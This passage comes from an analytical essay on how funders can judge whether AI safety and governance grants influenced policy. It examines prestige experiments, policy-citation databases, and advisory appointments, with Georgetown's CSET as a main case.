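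Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that hardly grew. Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology aims to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, cryobiologists passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies, and rewrote the bylaws to keep out new members with such links. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this hostility mattered, because what the two fields propose may not be feasible. Still, antagonizing established scientists is a plausible way for field-building to backfire, and a respected university lab that publishes technical work is a sensible precaution.

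A funder can't learn from any of this how often field-building works. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good histories existed, and few people write histories of fields that failed to attract people. Foundations might try to build 100 fields and see 20 flourish. If historians wrote about 18 of the successes and two of the failures, their readers would see a success rate of 90% when the true rate was 20%.

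Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy*, a list of case studies it commissioned, has a similar bias because many cover victories such as same-sex marriage and cheaper HIV drugs. One of them, *The Founding of the Center for Global Development* by the historian Benjamin Soskis, covers the growth of a think tank that urges rich countries to adopt policies that are better for the world's poor. The centre is a closer parallel to CSET at Georgetown than to Krueger's lab, but we can't learn from one successful think tank how many similar ones failed.

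### Harvard's briefing on Soviet warheads

In late 1991, a group of academics got a much quicker response from officials. The Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending American defence money to help secure them. The White House gave the plan little support, many in Congress saw it as foreign aid, and it failed. A few weeks later, Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar Act, which had many of the same provisions.

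Before Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act, the Harvard professor Ashton Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and then a larger group of senators, on a new report about the Soviet arsenal. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for the task force behind the report, and Carnegie's president arranged the first meeting. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser presents the law as an example of how much technology policy can achieve. He quotes Nunn's recollection that the report had an "astounding effect", and notes that the programme created by the law had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

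Historians can make a rough comparison with the failed first attempt. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of existing accounts for Open Philanthropy, says that the briefing convinced many senators that the problem was urgent, and that several opponents of the earlier plan changed their votes. But Lugar's support had also made the bill bipartisan, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. One dissertation that Soskis consulted credits those officials more than anyone else with creating the sense of crisis. Nunn had been worried since visiting Moscow after the failed coup that August, and the two senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, "but almost undoubtedly not as fast". Even a few months' delay could have mattered a great deal while a nuclear state was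 collapsing.

The speed is also a little misleading, because Carnegie had launched its programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and by 1991 the experts already existed. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes the programme's grants as an effort to revive the study of international security and build scholarship on nuclear issues. A Commonwealth Club account names Carter and William Perry of Stanford as the leaders of the academic team. Both later became secretaries of defence, so they were not typical professors. Harvard's name presumably helped Carter, but he also had a detailed answer to an urgent problem, a foundation president to introduce him and two senators who mostly agreed with him already.

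### The same report under another name

Experiments, unlike histories, can isolate the effect of a university's name. Carey Doberstein, a Canadian political scientist, gave civil servants in British Columbia excerpts of research on the minimum wage and on income-splitting, a tax policy. They rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from very credible to not credible at all. For half of the civil servants, he randomly switched the authors' names and left the text unchanged.

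In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein reports that the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300% when readers thought an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, came from the University of Toronto. The odds fell by 68% when he relabelled a paper by Toronto economists as the work of a left-leaning think tank.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these percentages exaggerate how many readers changed their minds, though the effects are still very large for a change of name. If 30% would have found the Fraser excerpt credible under its own name, nearly quadrupling the odds would raise that to a little over 60%. If 70% would have trusted the Toronto paper, the false label would cut that to about 43%.

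*Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports the same pattern among 701 policy analysts in four provincial governments. They rated academic research as more credible than work from think tanks and advocacy groups, regardless of content. Doberstein had reservations about this, saying in UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) that many officials were "in essence giving academics a free pass".

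For a funder, this is good evidence that academic standing affects credibility ratings, but almost no evidence that it leads to meetings or laws. The two think tanks also had well-known politics, so the gap between a neutral nonprofit and a university might be much smaller. A grant that moves an independent researcher into a university could earn the credibility bonus Doberstein found, while a grant to someone who already works at one, as Krueger did, mostly pays for more reports under the university's name.

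American officials seem fairly open to expertise. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates, and they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. AI safety has far fewer established findings to present. A good introduction to policymakers can also come from outside a university. In a field experiment discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer, acting on behalf of a caucus in a state legislature, briefed about 75 of its legislators on randomly chosen bills.

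In the experiment closest to AI policy, Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They measured engagement by clicks on links and by webinar registration and attendance. Compared with an email about the think tank's background, an email with expert information raised engagement by 28% and one with a story raised it by 34%. If 5% of offices would have engaged with the background email, those increases would bring the figure to 6.4% and 6.7%. The same think tank sent every email, so the experiment didn't test whether the sender's prestige matters, but it does suggest that a good story can get offices to engage at first about as well as expert information can.

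In *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins tested messages to more than 2,000 officials in Peru about a website that summarised research. The officials strongly preferred messages from American students to those from Peruvian students, so the source mattered a lot even when it was only a student. Telling officials that other people were interested had no effect, which casts some doubt on the theory that they will listen to AI safety researchers because everyone else has started to.

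The newest experiments test members of the public. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effects on the environment, attributed to a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's expectations by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The source clearly affected only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. However, the news version reported scientists' findings, so both texts had some scientific authority.

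Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a more relevant study. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw a social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources that included scientists, governments and AI companies. The dataset's description gives no results, but anyone with the data could check whether scientists were more believable than the other sources.

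Academic standing may also help less with voters than with civil servants. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a US panel from 2023 to 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Existential risk is also a hard subject to persuade people about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

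### Famous names in 2023

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of several leading AI companies. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that Bill Gates also signed, but that most leaders of the biggest technology firms dismissed the possibility of extinction.

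None of these people owed their fame to AI safety funders. Their signatures probably accounted for most of the statement's effect, since few newspapers would have covered the same sentence from twenty postdocs, but nobody seems to have measured this. Hinton had also begun to warn about AI in public earlier that month, so some of the attention would have come without any statement. Funders can more plausibly take credit for the work of organising the statement, and for any part their grantees played in persuading the famous signatories. One grantee, Stuart Russell, signed it.

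The number of signatories may have mattered as well as their fame. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed made them perceive more agreement, which in turn raised their support for AI research. Those messages were about beneficial AI, and a warning might work differently. Researchers could use Doberstein's method to test whether fame matters. They could show officials the same sentence with either famous signatories or little-known academics whom safety funders support, and see which version gets a meeting.

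It would also help to ask the signatories what changed their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how different safety arguments shifted their views, and a similar survey could ask the signatories whose arguments they had read. If many of the eminent signatories named researchers in funded labs, the funders would deserve much more of the credit.

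Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed responses from nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most were preoccupied with how people use AI now. They may still think extinction is possible, but the finding suggests that two Turing Award winners had not persuaded the whole field to make it the main concern.

Money from a safety funder can also make research less credible. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected AI Impacts of slanting a survey's questions on existential risk because it had taken money from effective altruist donors. One of those donors was Effective Altruism Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. Even a Cambridge professor may face the same suspicion if most of their lab's money comes from such donors.

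## Counting citations in policy documents

A policy citation is a reference to research in a document by a government, an international body or a think tank. Officials who use a paper may cite it in their next publication. These citations are public and dated, and software can count them easily, so they are an obvious place to look for the influence that funders hoped to gain at Berkeley, Cambridge and Georgetown. They are good for finding documents that deserve a closer look, but counting them is a poor way to measure influence, because a document can cite a paper that didn't influence it, and influence often goes uncited.

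### How a database finds a citation

Overton, a London company, launched its index of policy documents in 2019 and describes it as the largest in the world. Its software collects reports, white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and legal documents from the websites of selected organisations. It looks for text that resembles a reference, picks out elements such as the title and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. If there is a match, Overton records the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier, and links it to the policy document. The software finds references to other policy documents by searching Overton's own index.

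An appraiser needs both searches because a journal article from Krueger's lab would normally be in Crossref, whereas a report that CSET puts on its own website may appear only as a policy document. Both searches can miss preprints and blog posts, which AI safety researchers use a lot.

Most policy documents cite no research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents in the Overton index in June 2025 and found scholarly references in 7.7% of them and references to other policy documents in 10.6%. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) found that 4.4% of the files in an older, smaller version of the index contained 89% of the scholarly references. One long report can therefore add more to a centre's total than dozens of short ones.

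### Gaps in the record

Overton's *How international are your sources?* lists 193 countries and territories and 74 languages in the database, but some countries contribute very few documents. Murat and colleagues found that the United States accounts for 40% of the index, and documents in English contain 83% of the scholarly references. The software works best on Western referencing styles and works poorly on local literature without a DOI, so Japanese and Chinese officials probably cite more research than the database shows.

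Policy citation data has a gap in its coverage of China, which matters for anyone interested in AI. In Szomszor and Adie's data, China ranked second in the world for academic articles but only eighth for indexed policy documents. If a safety lab influenced Chinese policymakers, its citation count would probably not show it.

The type of publisher matters even more than the country. The first two columns of figures below come from Murat and colleagues, and multiplying them gives the third.

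| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Share of all documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | about 52% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | about 24% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 8.0% | 20.9% | about 22% |
| Others, mainly repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% | about 3% |

Think tanks publish one in seventeen policy documents, but nearly a quarter of the policy documents that cite research. A centre can easily collect a respectable number of "policy" citations without being cited in a single government document.

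The totals also depend heavily on the database. *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx, 2015) used records from another company, Altmetric, to check 191,276 papers on climate change. Although governments had debated the subject for decades, only 1.2% of the papers had any policy citation, and 79% of those had exactly one. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) used Overton's index and found that about 5% of papers in all fields had a policy citation, against 1.1% in an earlier study based on Altmetric. The figure was probably higher because Overton held more documents.

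A centre's count could double between 2022 and 2026 because the database grew, even if the centre's influence didn't. Comparing it with similar centres, in the same database and on the same day, is more informative. Most papers have no policy citations. At the 5% rate, a lab with 40 papers would expect two of them to be cited in policy documents. An AI lab might expect fewer, because Bornmann and colleagues found that policy documents rarely cite computer science.

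### Whether the counts match other evidence

British researchers with public grants must report any resulting influence on policy. Szomszor and Adie compared those reports with Overton's counts for 67,702 projects and found a correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 18% of their variation (0.42 squared). Adie founded Overton, and the company that runs it paid for the study, so the study is unlikely to understate how well the two measures agree.

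The correlation fell to 0.32 when the comparison included only the influence that researchers had reported as citations. This is odd, since the database is supposed to detect citations. Only 1.2% of projects reported a policy citation, so perhaps researchers don't notice most of them or don't bother to report them.

In 2014, British universities submitted case studies of how their research had affected the world outside academia, and expert panels scored them. Szomszor and Adie also tested whether departments whose research was highly cited in policy documents received more top scores. The correlation was 0.52 in economics and 0.30 in computer science. In law and in politics it was lower than 0.30 and not statistically significant. Computer science, law and politics cover most academic work on AI safety and governance. However, many computer science departments wrote their case studies about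 products and companies, so we'd expect a weak correlation there even if policy citations were an excellent measure of influence on policy.

*Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, an analysis of nearly 150,000 articles, found that citations by other scholars had the strongest positive effect on citations in policy documents. News and blog coverage also had a positive effect, while mentions on the social network X had a negative effect.

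*From Evidence to Impact* (2026) examined guidelines for treating diabetes and distinguished "token" citations, where a paper is in the references but gets no credit in the text, from "hidden" ones, where the text credits research without a formal reference. Both were common. Token citations were associated with scientific impact, whereas hidden citations were associated with actual impact on patients and carers. Diabetes guidelines are very different from AI policy, but if the pattern holds there, a database of formal references would reflect a lab's credibility more than its influence. An appraiser who had already valued the lab's academic reputation would then count part of it twice.

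### What the citation is doing there

Finding out why policy documents cite papers requires reading the documents. In *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?* (2023), Yu, Murat and colleagues tried to find the citation behind each of 885 Altmetric records. They had to discard 29% of the records. Some of the documents were no longer online or weren't policy documents, and others didn't mention the paper. A few records listed the policy document as a paper that cited itself.

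Of the remaining citations, 41% supported an argument in the document, 21% gave the source of a fact, figure or idea, and 18% offered background or further reading. Another 11% appeared only in the bibliography. Only 7.5% were what the researchers called constructive, meaning that the document built new ideas on the paper or analysed its contents. At those rates, a raw count of 100 would include 71 real citations, about five of them constructive.

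Five is probably too harsh as an estimate of influence, because an official whom a paper has persuaded will cite it in support of an argument. The sample also took no more than five records from each publisher, so a tiny institute had as much weight as the World Health Organization. A supporting citation looks the same whether the official read the paper before making a decision or went looking for it afterwards. Daniel Eth had this worry about politicians who cite academic arguments. Dates can sometimes show which came first. If a minister announced a policy in March and the June white paper cites a paper published in May, that paper didn't influence the decision unless the minister's staff had seen a draft.

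In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) examined 86 documents on childhood obesity from the New South Wales government. The documents cited research mostly to support an argument or a choice of solution, but the researchers often couldn't tell why a particular paper was cited. They concluded that a citation showed that the research was relevant and accessible to officials, but not always that it had influenced policy.

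They also found that research outside peer-reviewed journals, such as surveys and evaluations, appeared in more of the documents than journal articles did. The state's health bodies had commissioned or funded nearly all the local research of this kind. Officials may be more inclined to use research they have asked for. If so, a safety centre that answers a ministry's question in a plain report could have more influence but fewer Crossref citations than one that publishes in a famous journal.

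An organisation may also cite a paper to dispute it. In the data that Bornmann and colleagues used, the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, had cited 12,914 climate papers, compared with 4,725 for the UK government's website. A simple count would credit those papers with influence on an organisation that was trying to refute them. Something similar is likely in AI, where groups that oppose regulation have good reason to cite the safety papers they disagree with.

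### When the field cites itself

AI safety is a small field with a few large funders, so many of the organisations that cite a grantee will be grantees too. If a CSET report cites a CHAI paper, for example, the citation may be deserved, but it shows that one Open Philanthropy grantee has read another's work. It becomes evidence of influence on government only if an official acts on the report. Even then, the funder can't credit the full value of that action to both grants.

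Grantees can also help write official documents. The *International AI Safety Report* is the obvious one to check. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and about 100 people contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Stuart Russell of CHAI was a senior adviser.

The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, so it would naturally cite work by its own contributors. A reference in it to a CHAI paper is reasonable evidence that other experts think the paper matters, but weak evidence that any government has used the paper, even though governments asked for the report. An appraiser can check for overlap by hand, listing every reference to the centre's work and marking those with an author who also contributed to the report. The unmarked references are better evidence, although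 contributors may also favour their colleagues and former students.

Climate research has had this kind of document for much longer. In Bornmann and colleagues' data, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the literature, cited 54,251 papers, more than any other source. Because it cites so many, a citation there is weak evidence that a paper affected policy. The same researchers propose that science reaches legislation through a chain of documents, from assessment reports to briefs and summaries, then government reports, and finally laws. Tracing that chain for AI means finding government documents that cite the safety report and checking whether the passage they rely on came from the centre's research. No database will find the link to the centre's research, because the government document's footnote will name only the report.

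A centre could easily raise its citation count. It could split one report into five briefs that cite the same papers, or submit evidence that cites many of its own publications to every parliamentary inquiry. Murat and colleagues note that Overton labels documents by where it collected them, even when someone else wrote them. If Overton collects the centre's submission from a parliament's website, parliament may appear to have cited the centre.

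### Advice without a footnote

All of these problems inflate the count, but it can also be too low. More than a quarter of the obesity documents that Newson and colleagues studied were not public, and the researchers had to request them from the health ministry. Of the 27 documents that cited peer-reviewed obesity research, 21 were public, so even a perfect web search would have missed six. The team did not ask for cabinet papers or ministers' briefing notes, which would have contained much of the important advice.

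Spoken advice is harder still to trace. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, gives the example of Professor David Chan, whom speakers in Singapore's parliament mentioned without citing any article. Ashton Carter briefed the senators in person on Soviet warheads. CSET's intended audience in defence and intelligence does much of its work in secret, so a lack of citations there is very weak evidence about CSET's influence. A lack of citations from an agency that publishes long, well-referenced consultations would be a bad sign. Invitations to testify or to join an advisory body can provide some of the missing evidence, though they have problems of their own.

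### How long citations take

Szomszor and Adie found that research was about ten years old on average when a policy document cited it. Bornmann and colleagues got 6.7 years for all policy documents and 5.8 years for those on climate change. At least part of the difference arises because the lower figures leave out papers from before 1996, which are the oldest references.

Neither number measures how soon a new paper is first cited. If officials cite a paper one year after it appears and again after eleven years, its average age when cited is six years, but it had some influence after one year. Policy documents on COVID-19 drew on very recent research, so officials can move quickly when a subject is urgent. AI is a young and fast-growing field, which should make its references younger than average.

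Citation counts will make recent grants look worse than they are. If a doctoral student joined Krueger's lab in 2021 and published a first paper in early 2023, a policy citation at the average age of 6.7 years would come in late 2029. Finding no citations in 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence against the grant. A funder who expects transformative AI before 2029 may reasonably give later citations less value because they would come too late to matter, but that doesn't make the early count more reliable.

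### Two invented centres

In an invented example, two university centres, Northgate and Southgate, have the same budget and age, and a database lists 40 policy citations for each.

| | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw policy citations | 40 | 40 |
| From governments and international bodies | 24 | 15 |
| Leaving out documents that the centre's staff helped to write | 8 | 14 |
| Where the document builds a recommendation on the research | 1 | 4 |

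Northgate has 24 citations in official documents and Southgate has 15, so an appraiser who sorts citations only by type of document will prefer Northgate. But 16 of Northgate's citations are in one chapter of an international assessment, and two of its own professors wrote that chapter. Excluding self-citations like these leaves Northgate with 8 and Southgate with 14. The appraiser who reads those 22 passages will find that seven of Northgate's are in lists of further reading or support a point the government had already announced. Four of Southgate's are in separate documents that use its research to choose between two testing rules.

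Southgate now looks better, though only by four documents to one. Northgate's professors may also have changed the assessment a great deal by writing part of it, and the table no longer shows that influence. The appraiser should credit it once, as advisory work, and not as 16 citations. With so few documents left, calling the five officials who wrote them would be quicker and more reliable than devising a weighting system.

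### A procedure for an appraiser

1. Write down which officials the grant was meant to reach and what they might do differently. If they seldom publish documents with references, use another measure.
2. Search two databases if possible. Search for the names of the centre and its researchers as well as their papers, and include reports that have no DOI.
3. Open every document, or a random sample if there are hundreds. Throw out dead links, false matches and translations of the same text, and count each remaining document once however many of the centre's papers it cites.
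4. Sort the documents by who wrote them. Put aside those by the centre's own staff and by other grantees of the same funder.
5. Read the passage around each citation and note whether the document relies on the research, mentions it in passing or attacks it. Check whether the decision came before the research.
6. Do the same for a similar centre that the funder did not support, using the same databases on the same day.
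7. Ask the authors of the most promising documents how they found the research and what they would have written without it. Their answers are a first step towards the counterfactual share, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the grant.
8. If the search finds nothing, record how old the research is and how much of the intended audience's work is public. For a three-year-old lab that advises a security agency, leave the estimate of influence roughly where it was.

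## Counting advisory appointments, testimony and moves into government

Officials who want more than a report can ask its author to join a panel, testify at a hearing or work for them. Most of these invitations are public, so they reveal some of the spoken advice that citation databases miss. Officials also risk more by inviting someone than by citing them in a footnote, since they have to deal with the consequences of a bad appointment. However, governments mostly appoint people who already have standing, so an appraiser has to work out whether the grant contributed.

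### How much power each role carries

A seat on a large consultative panel carries the least power. The *Jason Matheny* page of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists CSET's founding director as a civil society member of its Expert Group on AI Futures. The seat shows that the organisers wanted someone like Matheny in the discussion, but not that any government took his advice. Organisers who recruit by category may also care more about having the head of a think tank than about which one they get.

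Testimony is somewhat better evidence, because a committee has time for only a few witnesses and its members can question them. But staff may choose a witness because they already know and like what that person will say, and the committee doesn't have to act on the testimony.

The chair of an official report has more influence, at least over what governments read. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, could affect how the report's roughly 100 contributors presented the evidence, though the report can't oblige any government to act. He had publicly signed the statement on extinction risk months before governments commissioned the report, so they evidently didn't think this concern disqualified him. That is modest evidence that the subject itself had gained standing.

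A post with authority over decisions carries the most power, as Matheny's career illustrates. He served on the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended several changes to national AI policy in early March 2021. According to FedScoop, he then took a White House job in which he would help oversee those changes. He held three titles across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but he was an adviser and coordinator, and the president still made the biggest decisions.

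### Three people from Georgetown

Matheny already sat on the commission when Open Philanthropy made its 2019 grant, so an appraiser should not count that appointment. The White House jobs came after the grant and need more thought.

Three people from CSET took senior technology posts under President Biden: Matheny, former senior fellow Tarun Chhabra, and Ben Buchanan, who ran the centre's project on AI and cybersecurity. CSET announced the first two moves. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records obtained under freedom of information law, reports that Matheny himself hired Buchanan. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Senator Ted Cruz later criticised this type of arrangement.

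| | Before CSET | In the Biden White House | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the intelligence community's research agency; member of the AI commission | Three technology and security titles, March 2021 to June 2022 | President of RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council staff; Pentagon speechwriter | Senior director for technology and national security | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
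| Ben Buchanan | Cybersecurity researcher at Harvard | Director for technology and national security; later special adviser for AI | Assistant professor at Johns Hopkins |

CSET's biography *Tarun Chhabra* is the source for Chhabra's earlier posts. The information about his move to Anthropic comes from a weaker source, the *Tarun Chhabra* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which copies Wikipedia.

Matheny and Chhabra had both worked in national security before CSET, so they could probably have found jobs in the new administration without it. The grant more plausibly contributed to Buchanan's appointment. The biography that Open Philanthropy published in 2019 lists no previous government post for him, and working at CSET made him a colleague of the man who later hired him. But he had worked on AI before CSET. When he spoke at a Washington think tank in 2024, his host recalled meeting him at Harvard's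 Belfer Center in about 2016, when he was writing a paper on machine learning for policymakers (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

People from other think tanks also joined the new administration. The day after the inauguration, the Center for a New American Security congratulated nine of its experts and alumni, and at least two of its board members, on their appointments (CNAS, 2021), a longer list than CSET's. The Belfer Center's *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve Nation* similarly reports that several of the center's alumni were at the National Security Council. A new president has thousands of jobs to fill and recruits from institutions like these, so three appointments alone don't suggest that CSET was exceptional. They are more impressive because all three were in technology and security, the subject Open Philanthropy had paid CSET to study.

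Academics' advisory appointments are just as hard to attribute to a funder. Bengio's Turing Award would have made him an obvious candidate to chair a report on AI, so even a funder that had supported some of his safety research could claim little credit. It is less clear how much credit a funder could claim for Stuart Russell's role as a senior adviser to the same report. By the time governments commissioned it, Open Philanthropy had been funding his Berkeley centre for seven years. The centre had given him colleagues and students who worked on safety, but he had made his reputation before it existed.

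An appraiser could learn more about a funded lab's influence from the least famous contributors to an official report. If a recent doctoral graduate of the lab is invited to contribute because of papers written there, the lab is a plausible reason for the invitation, whereas it might have made no difference to an invitation for someone as well known as Stuart Russell.

### Losing the director and renewing the grant

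Matheny's departure for the White House was both a success and a loss. CSET aimed to prepare people for such jobs, but Open Philanthropy had said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support before and after that move. In January 2021 it recommended another $8 million, and the Good Ventures notice still described CSET as a new think tank led by Matheny and summarized his intelligence career. He left in March. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) did not name a leader. It reported that in August Open Philanthropy recommended $38,920,000 over three years, or about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the original grant.

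Open Philanthropy presumably reconsidered and decided that CSET could manage without its founder. In its published explanation, it doesn't discuss the question or give the number of appointments, hearings or briefings. It says only that the money would add to the original support, particularly for work on security and AI. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the three White House jobs helped win the renewal.

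CSET was more forthcoming. Its new director, Dewey Murdick, called the money "validation funding" in The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* and said the centre had begun to affect policy. The student newspaper and CSET both put the increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the notice, and neither explains the difference. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the three grants total $101.92 million.

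The funder's support for individuals is harder to follow than its support for centres. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* (2021) records $246,564 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy but doesn't name the fellow, so outsiders cannot check where that person went next. The same page mentions a later gift of $2.5 million to RAND, to be spent at the discretion of Matheny, who has run the research organisation since July 2022. Anything he has achieved with that money should be counted under that gift rather than the grant that launched CSET.

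### Eight testimonies

In its annual report, CSET (2023) counted eight testimonies, more than 300 briefings and more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers". It didn't define "engagement", which could presumably mean anything from a long private meeting to a conversation at a conference.

The eight testimonies are easier to check because the report gives their dates. Five were before committees of Congress, two were before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and the eighth was probably a session at the National Academies. One of the five congressional appearances was at a hearing on North Korea's illicit IT work, and another was at a hearing on China and intellectual property. The other three were about AI. Murdick gave two of them, and in the third Anna Puglisi spoke partly about protecting American research from China. An appraiser interested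 in the risks of advanced AI could easily count only two of the eight testimonies.

Testimony by an organisation's alumni can be counted twice. The House science committee heard Murdick on 22 June 2023, and *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) is a witness biography for a hearing of the same committee that day. Matheny, a CSET alumnus, appeared as president of RAND. If CSET counts its alumni and RAND counts its president, both will claim his testimony. A funder that supports both organisations should count it once.

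The count also seems to fall sharply after 2023. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names four witnesses at three hearings, only two of which were before Congress. For 2025, CSET (2026) names two witnesses. The drop may not mean that CSET lost standing, because the later reports list highlights and may omit some hearings. Congress was also unusually interested in AI in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The number of hearings on a subject depends on what politicians are worried about that year, so an appraiser should compare CSET's share of AI witnesses from year to year.

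### What the appointees did

An appointment is valuable to a funder only if the appointee does something useful with it. Buchanan is the easiest of the three to assess because he talked about his work in public. The Washington Examiner reports that he had a leading part in the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. At CSIS, he discussed the president's executive order on AI and a memorandum on AI and national security, which he described as a plan for bringing the newest systems into government.

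Open Philanthropy worried about premature regulation, so it would probably have liked Buchanan's statement that the administration had kept a light touch. He also argued that "you can go faster when you go safer", comparing AI with railways, where safety standards allowed trains to speed up. But he repeatedly spoke of keeping America ahead of China, which is close to the focus on superiority that had troubled Open Philanthropy. An appraiser can be confident that Buchanan had influence but unsure whether it was good or bad. The chip restrictions may be the best result of the grant if they slow down a dangerous race, but they may have done harm if they make the two countries more hostile and less willing to cooperate on safety.

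Buchanan was also under no obligation to share a donor's aims. He told the Examiner that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, which is how the public would want an official to behave. A funder can help someone it agrees with become a stronger candidate, but it shouldn't expect to direct them once they have the job.

A funder could also count the chip policy several times in one appraisal. CSET believes that its research informed thinking about Chinese access to chipmaking equipment, its staff briefed officials, and one of its former staff helped write the chip restrictions. These may all have contributed to the same policy change.

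An election could undo much of this influence. Buchanan had 42 days left in office when he spoke at CSIS, and the incoming president had promised to revoke the executive order. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the Examiner reports that his administration later rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. Buchanan had predicted "far more continuity" on security and infrastructure, and some of the controls survived. In November 2025 a CSET analyst told CNBC that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were still holding China back.

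CSET's standing has lasted better than its alumni's jobs. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, was the main speaker at its conference in October 2025. Helen Toner, who became interim director that September, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner* page. CSET thanks Google.org and Eric Schmidt, among others, for gifts in 2025, but not Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. If officials keep inviting CSET's staff while other donors fund the work, the original grants will have helped to create standing that lasts after the grant money is spent.

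### Faster than footnotes, sometimes

Matheny joined the White House 26 months after the grant that launched CSET. Research is, on average, older than that when policy documents cite it, but CSET's first citations also came early. In an August 2021 announcement, CSET reported former staff at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, along with citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the AI commission. Matheny sat on the commission, so its citations are weaker evidence than the others. Both moves into government and citations had therefore appeared within 31 months of the grant, and neither measure was clearly faster.

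The appointments came quickly in large part because of the people CSET hired. A centre that recruits a former agency head can place him in government as soon as a suitable job comes up, while a lab like Krueger's has to train its students first.

Timing also mattered, because CSET opened two years before a new president took office and its staff had time to publish before hiring began. If Open Philanthropy had launched it in January 2021 and it had needed the same 26 months, its people would have been ready in March 2023. Most senior posts would have been full by then, with the next change of government nearly two years away. A funder with short timelines can't assume that useful jobs will open when its grantees are ready.

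### Questions to ask about an appointment

- What could this person decide, and how many other people had a say? A member of a 100-person panel and a White House coordinator should not each count as one appointment.
- When did the funder's money first reach them, and what had they already done? Leave out any role that began earlier, such as Matheny's seat on the commission.
- Who chose them, and did the grant bring the two together? Buchanan's case is stronger than Chhabra's because he had worked for Matheny at CSET.
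- Who would probably have had the role otherwise, and what would that person have done differently?
- Did they work on the subject the funder cares about? CSET's eight testimonies included one at a hearing on North Korea.
- Which of their decisions would the funder welcome, which would it regret, and which could it argue about either way?
- How much of their work survived the next change of government?
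- Has somebody already counted the same event as a citation or a briefing, or as another grantee's success?

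## Working out how much credit the grant deserves

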